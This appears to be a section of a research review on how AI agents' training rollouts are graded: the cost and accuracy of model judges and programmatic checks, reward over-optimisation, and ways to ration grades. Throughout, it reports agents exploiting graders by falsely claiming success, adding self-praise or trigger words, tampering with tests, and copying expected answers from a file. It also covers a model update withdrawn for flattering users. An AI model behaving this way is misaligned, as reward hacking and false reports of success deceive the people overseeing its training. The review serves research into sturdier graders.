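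On the training tasks, the policies trained with programmatic checks had a success rate 7 to 8 points higher. The same checks measured success on both training and new tasks, so the comparison favoured the policies trained on them. Those policies still did worse on new tasks, which suggests that they had partly learned to satisfy a particular set of checks. This is the risk with any proxy. A programmatic check on a slide, for example, can examine only the properties its author thought to include. With at most two dozen training tasks, a policy can learn many habits that satisfy those checks but do not carry over to other tasks.

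The checks also made mistakes, despite their low running cost. In about 1,000 trajectories from another collection, they disagreed 71 times with a judge based on OpenAI's Codex agent. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which grader sided with the judge in 48 of those cases. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with human verdicts, programmatic checks recognised only 56% of the successful trajectories.

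SeekJudge also gave more detailed rewards, combining a score for the whole trajectory with an average score for its steps. To see whether this detail explained its advantage, Wan and colleagues trained the smaller policy on slide-editing tasks with several versions of the reward. The policy succeeded on 30.4% of test tasks when trained with the programmatic checks, 35.9% with pass-or-fail verdicts from SeekJudge, and 38.8% with SeekJudge's full reward. Much of the improvement seems to come from the verdicts, though single runs vary by about two points.

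SeekJudge depended partly on the programmatic checks, because the team used about 1,000 rollouts graded by those checks to set the formula that turns the judge's ratings into a reward. With a formula that didn't use those rollouts, SeekJudge still beat the checks by 6.1 points on the slide-editing tasks. Building the judge also required larger models to produce its training examples and 41 hours of training on eight GPUs, whereas each policy took roughly a day to train on eight faster GPUs.

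Two other model judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, cost more per trajectory than SeekJudge and produced worse policies. The 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them scored 25.1% and 25.6% on new tasks, about five points below the one trained with programmatic checks. Replacing programmatic checks with a model judge therefore does not help by itself.

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the size of the judge fixed and improved its strategy. Their 4-billion-parameter judge decides what to check and sends a second model to look for evidence in the live application, such as a setting that no screenshot shows. They trained the judge to reach correct verdicts and to stop checking when it had enough evidence. Its agreement with OSWorld's programmatic checks rose from 73.7% to 82.0%, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.4 with the same procedure. The trained judge also used 57%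 fewer tokens on inspection than GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its instructions.

The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, once with the original judge and once with the improved one. They gave each policy four attempts at each of 280 tasks. The policy solved 43.9% of the tasks (123) before training, 45.7% (128) after training with the original judge and 47.1% (132) after training with the improved one. On the 74 tasks that combined several applications, none of which the policy had trained on, it solved 13, 15 and 17 respectively.

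During these runs, the improved judge agreed with the programmatic checks 81.4% of the time and the original judge 77.8%. If all the disagreements were random errors by the judges, the illustration would predict about 28% more signal per rollout from the improved judge. The result is in the predicted direction, but a difference of four tasks is too small to test the size of the effect.

Few other experiments have tested graders on agents that take many steps. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training an agent with a grader that relied partly on a model judge. The first version accepted false successes until the researchers added another check. Gupta and Joshi, who searched for work up to September 2026, found audits of agentic and long-horizon grading but no training studies. SeekJudge arguably counts as a training study, and *VeriCUA* appeared a month later. But SeekJudge's training rollouts were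 limited to 15 actions, far fewer than many long-horizon tasks require.

As on the banking tasks, the cheaper judge is sometimes more accurate. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared five judges on 100 personal-assistant tasks with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. Their own judge, SAURON, had the highest F1 score with all eight models they tried, and cost less than Gandalf, the strongest of the others. They have not reported training a policy with SAURON.

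The case where the illustration most favours an expensive grader therefore remains untested. On Wan and colleagues' benchmark of computer tasks, the Codex judge matched human verdicts better than SeekJudge did (F1 of 77.9% compared with 74.2%) but cost about a hundred times as much. Wan and colleagues did not train a policy with the Codex judge, and Wang, Lu and colleagues did not train one with GPT-5.4. If rollouts cost several dollars each, a few points of accuracy could justify a much higher price per grade, but only if the policy can't learn to cause the expensive judge's remaining errors.

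## Whether agents learn to exploit graders chosen for their price

A grader that errs at random mostly slows training, but one that keeps making the same mistake can train the policy to cause it. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the rollout actually succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on another feature of the rollout, such as its format or a certain phrase, that the policy can learn to produce.

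Averaging more grades reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a judge's bias towards long answers. Each update makes the agent more likely to produce outputs that the judge wrongly rewards, so a judge that was wrong about 1% of rollouts at the start of training may be wrong about most of them by the end.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their graders were reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict what people prefer. One large reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller ones to imitate it, then trained policies against the imitations. In their reinforcement learning runs, the score from the large model followed

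true score = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the grader. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger imitations, which cost more to run, generally allowed higher true scores.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect and can favour agreeable answers. The company said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

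Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a grader they had deliberately altered to make mistakes. When the grader wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy dropped the format and ended up performing about as well as one trained with correct grades. When it wrongly accepted answers that were nearly right, the policy converged on those. By about step 50, nearly every rollout earned a reward, which left little to learn from.

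The most severe damage came from a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy added it to calculations that were mostly correct, and its progress stalled. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy learned to write code and make up the output, and its true score fell almost to zero. The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, since training could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at first. A developer who picks a cheap grader because it made few mistakes in a test could therefore still ruin the policy.

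Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which mistake a policy will exploit first. The policy has to produce a trick before the judge can reward it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the trick × share of those the judge accepts

If a trick appears in 2% of 256 rollouts per step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy is rewarded for it about three times per step. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

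All of this exploitation happened on hard problems, where a rollout that tricks the grader is often the only one in its group to pass and so gets a large advantage. Agents usually fail long tasks, so these should reward exploitation more than short tasks do. However, the model almost never produced the tricks on its own (19 in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first taught it to use them. In three runs without this teaching, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps.

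### How well judges recognise failed attempts

An agent operating a computer can stop early and report that the task is done, a failure that is easy to mistake for success. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested whether model judges detect such failures. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks for websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and about 800 passed review. Agents from four model families attempted these, taking up to 100 steps. Three people independently judged each trajectory. All three agreed on 75% of the trajectories, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. This left 1,019 trajectories, 440 successes and 579 failures.

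The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each trajectory in the final set. At that rate, people would need about 40,000 hours to label the 51,200 rollouts in what Sun and colleagues call a modest training run.

The team tested 27 judges, each of which read the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the last five screenshots. A hard set contained 284 trajectories, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of the set were failures. The table shows some of the results, including one for OS-Shepherd-9B, a judge the team trained itself.

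| Judge | Cost of judging all 1,019 | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86–100 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $6.20 | 85.2% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% |

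Gemini 3 Flash was the best existing judge under $3. Over the full set, it came within three points of Claude Opus 4.8 at a small fraction of the price, but on the hard set it was almost 13 points behind. Even the best result on the hard set is unimpressive, because a judge that rejected everything would also have scored 69.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was more useful than such a judge only because it recognised about 70% of the successes.

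In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task, and this was the most common error for every judge. Sun and colleagues attribute it to judges relying on the agent's own account. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, whereas changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7%. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of a false claim of success. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so the account helps on average. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which suggests that most of the useful information is in the list of actions.

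Judges were also less accurate on longer trajectories. The team compared eight judges with the benchmark's programmatic checks on OSWorld tasks, and the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once a trajectory passed 16 steps. The share of failures they accepted as successes rose from 20% to 37%. The checks may be wrong in some of these cases, but five screenshots aren't enough to confirm everything an agent did over a long task.

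### When most rewarded attempts are failures

When successes are rare, most of the rollouts that a grader rewards may be false successes, and the OSReward results allow a rough estimate for real judges. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a policy to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task. Suppose the rate is 3% and the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted 97.5% of the successes and 19.7% of the failures in OSReward. Out of 1,000 rollouts:

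- 30 succeed, and the judge accepts about 29 of them.
- 970 fail, and the judge accepts about 191 of them.

The judge rewards about 220 rollouts, and 87% of them are failures. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, about 80% of the rewarded rollouts would still be failures. A judge that recognised successes as well as Claude Opus 4.8 would have to accept fewer than 3% of failures to bring that share below half. The strictest of the 27 judges, GPT-5.2, accepted 7.8% of failures.

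These acceptance rates come from a different mix of runs, in which capable agents succeeded 43% of the time. A policy that succeeds 3% of the time may fail in more obvious ways, and a judge would catch those failures more often. If its failures instead resembled those in the hard set, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 54.5% of failures, about 95% of the rewarded rollouts would be failures.

If the judge's errors are random, these false successes mainly slow learning. They are more dangerous when the accepted failures have something in common. For example, half of the failed rollouts might end with a confident claim of success, and the judge might accept 35% of those but only 4.4% of the others. These invented figures give the same overall rate of 19.7%. If the policy learned to end every failed rollout with such a claim, its pass rate would rise from 22% to 37%. To achieve the same increase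 through better work, it would have to raise its true success rate from 3% to 22%, which is much harder to learn than adding a sentence.

### Voting, re-running and a specially trained judge

Sun and colleagues tried several ways to get better verdicts from existing judges. Rerunning a judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts but did not make it more accurate overall. More reasoning added 2.8 points for the weakest judge they tested this way and 0.4 points for the strongest. A majority vote of the three best judges was about one point more accurate than the best alone, at several times the cost. For 99% of trajectories, at least one judge in the pool was right, but the judges tended to fail on the same trajectories, and voting gave no way to tell which judge to trust.

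Requiring every vote to be favourable uses the same money to make the judge stricter instead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system, ZeroGUI, that sharply reduced false successes this way. However, more real successes then go unrewarded, and unanimity offers little protection against a mistake that every vote shares. The survey calls the reliability of judges under sustained training an open problem.

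Sun and colleagues built the OS-Shepherd judges as a remedy. They collected about 320,000 verdicts from existing judges, kept trajectories on which strong judges nearly all agreed, and trained two small models on the results. They then trained each model further, mainly on false successes that it had caught only some of the time. On the hard set, the share of failures that the 9-billion-parameter model caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, while the share of successes it recognised fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. The 35-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the hard set and no better overall.

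If strong judges make the same mistake, filtering for agreement keeps the wrong verdict, and the new judge learns it. The team has not trained an agent against OS-Shepherd, so its resistance to a policy that is learning to fool it remains unknown.

Sun and colleagues estimate that grading 51,200 rollouts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. They conclude that reliable judging is too expensive for training. That is plausible for a university group training a small policy, but less so for a large developer. If each rollout cost $0.60, as in the banking tasks, the rollouts would cost about $31,000, and even the most expensive judge would account for only about 12% of the total cost. For a large developer, the bigger problem is that the best judge available still accepts 11% of failures.

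### What happens when policies train against these graders

In their SeekJudge experiments, Wan and colleagues graded every training rollout twice, once with the model judge that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's programmatic check. If the judge's pass rate rises much faster than the check's, the policy may be learning to pass the judge's grading without doing the task. The table shows the changes in both pass rates, in percentage points, over 75 training steps for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

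| Judge used as reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in check's pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The checks did not confirm five-sixths of the apparent improvement under CUAJudge. Some of it could still be real, because the checks also reject valid work, but that would affect all three judges. SeekJudge, the cheapest of the three per trajectory, had a much smaller unconfirmed rise. OS-Themis had the smallest, but it was so strict that it passed fewer rollouts than the checks did. The policy trained with it was also worse than the one trained with SeekJudge, so a judge that resists exploitation does not necessarily produce a better policy.

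In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as substantially more expensive to run. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models whether the policy deserved the credit it had just started to receive on particular criteria.

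With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving to 0.316. Paying more for grades helped here, although stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have avoided part of the loss.

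These were single written answers, and each setup was run only once. Reports on agents are less systematic, but they describe the same behaviour. The false successes in *Gaia2* came from an agent that filled its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the model judge until the developers added a general style check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. The model added praise of its own work, which raised the judge's scores, so the researchers based part of the reward on a programmatic check. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the reward from a vision model kept rising although the robot never completed the assembly.

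Agents can exploit even programmatic checks, the cheapest graders to run. Coding agents have tampered with tests and scoring programs to get passing grades, according to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models looking up a solution or finding it in a later version of the code. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file containing the expected answers and copied them into the reports, which passed.

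### Whether models now cheat less

Barber and Denain note that models improved at avoiding reward hacking over the year before their interviews. If that continues, a grader's loopholes may matter less, because a policy that rarely tries a trick will rarely be rewarded for it. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the trick would have low exposure even if the judge accepted it every time.

Even with low exposure, a policy may produce a trick once in a thousand rollouts by accident, and training can build on that one success. Many exploits also require no intention to cheat. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the most common problem was a judge giving full credit to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, and a policy can drift toward such answers without any apparent cheating. Despite the improvement, Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to exploitation as their top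 concern.

### Price or design

The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper graders are easier to fool, and so on whether paying more would prevent exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge gave about a seventh as much undeserved credit as the weak one. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, which they tested but did not use in training, wrongly accepted 5.0% of medical criteria, compared with 37.1% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

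Lyu and colleagues found an even sharper reversal, in which the policy never exploited their smallest judge, xVerify. That judge has half a billion parameters and rejected nearly every meaningless answer they tried. A general-purpose judge 14 times as large accepted one such answer on 69% of problems and another on 86%, and the policy exploited it in both runs. Greater accuracy did not reliably prevent exploitation either. On hard problems, the policy exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited the 93.3% accurate model it was built from in only one of three.

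A stronger judge can't fix a reward that leaves out something important. About 90% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to errors and other faults. On medical questions, the policy trained with the stronger judge learned to write longer answers that covered more points but contained more false claims. Leading models preferred its answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time when they judged overall quality without it.

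*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows how a grader's design affects training when price is largely removed as a factor. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, for which a program can calculate exactly which facts mattered. Training on that exact score raised the quality of the explanations from 0.731 to 0.871. A second program checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, so it could not penalise irrelevant ones. When trained on its score, the model cited more facts, and quality fell to 0.667 while the second program's score was 0.940. A model judge that made errors but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones did no harm.

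Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two prepared explanations and whether its scores were too high. They also ran a short trial to see how quickly rewards reached their maximum. Together, these tests predicted the kind of damage each grader would cause, but not reliably how much. Such testing is inexpensive, but someone has to prepare examples whose true quality is known.

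Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on programmatic checks for office work. They generated 603 checks, all of which gave the reference answer a perfect score. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the document. None of the 38 checks failed the altered version. Twenty-five still gave it a perfect score, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by at most 10.7%, because many minor items outweighed it. They propose failing the whole document if a central fact is wrong and awarding partial credit only for the rest. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running a check.

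The main expense is finding the faults. A founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to harden a task against exploitation. If each round involved 64 test rollouts at $0.60 each and two hours of work at the $150 an hour implied by Mechanize's job advertisement, it would cost about $340. Five rounds would cost about $1,700, close to the top of the usual price range for a whole task. This supports the build-cost view for tasks whose results a program can check once its author has found the loopholes.

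Price still matters for work that only a strong judge or an expert can assess, because finding the exploits requires grades that the developer can trust. Mahmoud and colleagues needed three leading models to check every criterion in a sample of answers at each interval. They also tested a cheaper warning sign, which compares how likely the policy is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its context. In all four runs, this measure and the three models' score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The measure can show, without an outside judge, when a policy has stopped improving, but the developer still needs trusted grades to find out what the policy has learned to exploit.

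## Whether grades can be rationed across attempts

A developer who can't afford an accurate grade for every rollout could buy accurate grades for a few and train on the rest with a cheaper signal, or with none. Rationing of this kind reduces the number of accurate grades, whereas checking many criteria in one session, replacing a large judge with small classifiers, or training a judge such as OS-Shepherd makes each grade cheaper. The idea of rationing grades predates language-model agents by several years.

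### Early versions of the idea

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. The developer wants work that a user would approve of after inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. The developer therefore relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

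Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but has to do well on all of them. It may see rewards for a random sample of attempts, or request the rewards it would learn most from. An agent that ignored the attempts without visible rewards would learn very slowly. To learn faster, it has to work out which easily observed signs predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would also discourage deception. A robot that hides a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, and so loses information it needs.

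*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that sees a reward only if it pays a fee, so the agent has to estimate what the information is worth. Suppose its usual approach succeeds half the time, and a new approach succeeds either 40% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. Without more information, the agent should switch, and it will succeed 60% of the time on average. If it could learn the new approach's true rate first, it would switch only if that rate was 80%, and would succeed 65% of the time on average. The information would add five successes per 100 remaining attempts, so it justifies a higher fee early in training, when more attempts remain. But one reward doesn't reveal a success rate, and the value of each observation depends on which other rewards the agent will observe later. Calculating that value exactly is intractable even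 when the agent just chooses repeatedly among a few options, so Krueger and colleagues tested rules of thumb.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor, a separate system with its own states and penalties that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent may have to switch on a sensor, for example, or ask a person to watch. Unseen rewards still count towards its performance. If the training software recorded them as zero instead, an agent receiving negative rewards would learn to avoid the monitor.

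Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made rationing work with people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents played Atari video games and controlled simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward for every moment of behaviour. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

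e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had people compare less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. In the Atari experiments, about 5,500 comparisons guided 50 million steps of play. The results matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and were worse on others.

The predictor graded the other 99% of the behaviour. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured the over-optimisation of this kind of proxy. To choose which clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and picked the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked less well than picking clips at random.

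### Ranking a group with fewer comparisons

Comparisons are also useful for training language-model agents, because a judge that scores rollouts one at a time may barely separate them. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy's rollouts become more alike as it improves, and the judge scores nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's random variation is then about as large as the differences between rollouts. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it magnifies that noise into large advantages.

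Comparing rollouts directly is more reliable, but a group of N has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The team's cheaper alternative is a seeded tournament. With eight rollouts, it works as follows:

1. The policy produces one rollout without randomness, always choosing its most likely next token, and seven with randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first, and the scores from these seven comparisons give a provisional ranking.
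3. The rollouts enter a knockout bracket in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. This takes four comparisons, then two, then one.
4. Rollouts that survive longer rank higher. Average scores from earlier comparisons separate those that go out in the same round.

The tournament takes 14 comparisons instead of 28. The judge makes each comparison in both orders, so this requires 28 judge calls instead of 56. The provisional ranking keeps two of the best rollouts from meeting in the first round.

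Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning with each scheme. The win rate below is the share of decided comparisons in which two model judges preferred the policy's plan to one from a strong commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%.

| Scheme | Comparisons, 8 rollouts | Comparisons, 64 rollouts | Win rate, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
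| Compare each rollout with one reference | 7 | 63 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (rollouts with equal records meet) | 12 | 192 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random starting order | 14 | 126 | 30.2% |
| Seeded tournament | 14 | 126 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 2,016 | 32.9% |

The figures for 64 rollouts are calculated from the formulas, since the largest group the team tested was 16. The seeded tournament nearly matched the full comparison on average, but results varied by task. It scored higher on searching for nearby places (69.9% against 66.3%) and more than six points lower on planning routes. Each of the five kinds of task had only 50 test cases, so some of this variation may be chance.

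A developer could use the comparisons this avoids to rank larger groups. Ranking 16 rollouts by tournament takes 30 comparisons, about as many as comparing all pairs among eight, and the win rate with 16 was 41.8%. However, the developer has to generate twice as many rollouts.

The tournament saves money only relative to comparing all pairs. A judge that scored each of 64 rollouts once would read 64 trajectories. The tournament's judge makes 252 calls and reads two trajectories in each, 504 in total. At ten cents per trajectory read, scoring would cost $6.40, the tournament $50.40 and the full comparison $806.40. Zhang and colleagues found the extra reading worthwhile, because training on individual scores from the same judge left the win rate at 16.4%. However, the judge saw only the final answers when scoring individually, whereas in the tournament it also saw the reasoning and tool calls.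 Some of the improvement may come from this additional information rather than from comparing trajectories.

Ranking also picks a best and a worst rollout in every group, even when all of them succeed or all of them fail. In a group of eight, the best gets an advantage of about +1.53 and the worst about −1.53. On a hard task, this may give the policy useful credit for partial progress, or it may reward the failed rollout whose transcript looks best to the grader.

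*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that tries to get more from each comparison instead of making fewer. The judge also names the steps that won the comparison. If a rollout has a positive advantage, those steps receive up to twice that advantage, with more weight on steps named in later rounds, where the opponents were stronger. The policy gets feedback on individual steps without a separate grade for each. But if the judge misidentifies what made a rollout good, training reinforces the wrong step.

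### One check for a whole group

When rollouts end in short answers, many will give the same answer, and a single check can settle the reward for all of those. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer goes to a checking system built on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. If the system proves that answer correct, every rollout that gave it earns 1 and the others earn 0. Each training step therefore needs at most 128 checks for 1,024 rollouts.

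When the system finds no proof, the most common answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate the problem or missed a proof that exists. Rewarding the most common answer in these cases can badly damage the policy. Averaged over nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.16 when trained this way, compared with 41.42 when trained on majority votes without proofs. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was similarly harmed, but a Llama model lost very little.

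Chen, Fu and colleagues use a different fallback, which gives the majority answer a reward close to zero and rewards the other answers according to their popularity. Suppose five rollouts answer A, two answer B and one answers C. If the check on A fails, the two B rollouts get advantages of about +1.20 and the C rollout gets about −2.26. The system never checks B or C, so if C is correct, the policy learns to avoid a correct answer because it was rare.

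With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.90, the same as a model trained with the correct answers, and the other two models came within 0.4 points of their counterparts. Giving no reward after a failed check also worked reasonably well, with scores 0.7 to 1.9 points lower. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model judge, and most of the system's mistakes arose in translating problems into Lean. However, it recognised only 88.0% of the correct answers, compared with 96.1% for the judge.

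Rationing grades could save a lot of money when graders are expensive. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 64 rollouts at $1 each cost a total of $6,464 if an expert grades every one, but $164 if one expert grade covers the whole group. However, two valuation spreadsheets are almost never identical, so an expert's approval of one doesn't establish whether the other 63 are acceptable.

### Stopping groups that have nothing to teach

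DAPO drops groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward, but only after grading them. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) try to recognise these groups before their rollouts finish. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with eight rollouts per task and up to 30 actions per rollout. About 40% of groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

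The rule pauses each group of eight rollouts after ten actions and measures how much their action sequences differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average difference is below 0.12, it ends the group. The reasoning is that rollouts that have done the same thing so far will probably end the same way.

Over four pairs of training runs, the rule stopped about 18% of groups and shortened training by 10.7%. Policies trained with the rule succeeded on 44.0% of new tasks, compared with 41.5% for those trained without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

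The environment graded these tasks for free, so all the savings came from rollouts. The same rule would be more valuable with an expensive grader, because stopping a group after ten of 30 actions saves at most two-thirds of its rollout cost but all its grading cost. Stopping 18% of groups would cut the total grading cost by 18%. Even a perfect rule could cut it by only 40% here, much less than the eightfold difference between two judges on the banking tasks.

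The rule may also help less on difficult tasks. In a preliminary test on 100 groups, it stopped 7 of the 14 groups in which every rollout succeeded, but only 10 of the 25 in which every rollout failed. Rollouts can fail in many ways, so a group whose rollouts will all fail may still look varied after ten steps. A looser threshold would stop more of these groups, but also more groups with mixed results.

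### Paying once and reusing the result

A developer can also use a strong model to decide how to grade a task, then apply that decision cheaply to every rollout. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues tested this on software repairs in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the code and writes a rubric, with more than 20 criteria on average. GPT-5 then marks each patch against the rubric without running any code.

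Writing the rubric cost about $0.245 per task, and grading each patch cost $0.003, for a total of $0.293 per task with 16 patches. Five passes with 64 rollouts each would bring the total to about $1.21, or less than half a cent per grade. Having the same agent write tests instead cost more upfront ($0.499) but less per patch ($0.001), so tests would become cheaper after 127 patches.

The rubrics were better than the generated tests at picking the best of 16 patches. For one of the two coding models in the study, picking at random solved 22.6% of problems, picking with the tests solved 33.6%, picking with the rubrics solved 40.6%, and picking perfectly would have solved 51.4%. Picking with rubrics written from the problem description alone, without exploring the code, solved 4.0 percentage points fewer problems than picking with the full rubrics.

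Correct patches by human programmers averaged only 0.82 out of 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, partly because the rubrics were too specific about where to make a change. The researchers also had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed the real tests but scored poorly on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the reasons for the low scores useful, such as a missed root cause, and 46% unhelpful, often because they were redundant or too specific.

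Picking the best of 16 patches is also easier than supplying a training reward, because the policy that wrote the patches never adjusted to the rubric. A policy in training would have hundreds of chances to find the rubric's gaps. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI leave testing the rubric as a training reward to future work.

A set of programs can serve as the judge. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs for each collection of written answers. Each program scored an aspect of quality, such as whether an answer stays on topic. The researchers kept fewer than 20 programs and combined their votes, giving more weight to those that seemed more accurate. Judging then required no model. The programs picked the better of two answers 78.11% of the time, compared with 85.72% for the best model judge. They matched a 13-billion-parameter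 judge and ran 47 times as fast.

The programs still depend on trusted grades, since Huang and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs from each collection to select and calibrate them. Experts in *GDPval* needed over an hour per comparison, so 500 such comparisons would cost more than $50,000 at $100 an hour. A developer could spread that cost over millions of grades, but many of the programs measure surface features, such as overlap in vocabulary, that a policy could learn to produce without writing better answers. Huang and colleagues did not test this by training a policy against the programs.

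### Sending only doubtful cases to an expensive grader

If a cheap grader can tell when it is unsure, the developer can reserve the expensive grader for those cases. The average cost of a grade is then

cost of the cheap grade + share escalated × cost of the expensive grade

If a one-cent judge checks every rollout and sends 5% of them to a $100 expert, grading costs an average of $5.01 per rollout. This is about a twentieth of the cost of using the expert every time, but still several times the cost of running a typical rollout.

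Huang and colleagues grade with programs and send a case to a language model when the programs disagree or their combined vote is close to even. With a 7-billion-parameter model handling those cases, the system was 5.0% more accurate than the model alone and 2.9 times as fast.

The VeriCUA judge applies the idea to computer use. It first uses screenshots to mark each success condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved, then sends a second model to check only the unresolved ones in the live application. One violated condition is enough to reject a rollout, so if a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, for instance, the inspection can end at the first slide without notes.

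Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the judge with a reward that was highest for a correct verdict without an inspection, and they penalized an incorrect verdict more if the judge had not inspected. The trained judge's agreement with OSWorld's programmatic checks was 82% when it could inspect up to twice and 74.09% when it could not inspect. A single inspection made up most of the difference.

During agent training, the judge requested inspections at a rate of only 4.28%. If that rate is the share of rollouts inspected, inspection can have changed at most about 4% of the verdicts, and the screenshots must have been enough for most of the rest. Most of the judge's mistakes, which affected nearly 19% of rollouts, must then have come in rollouts for which it requested no inspection, so a better inspector would not correct them.

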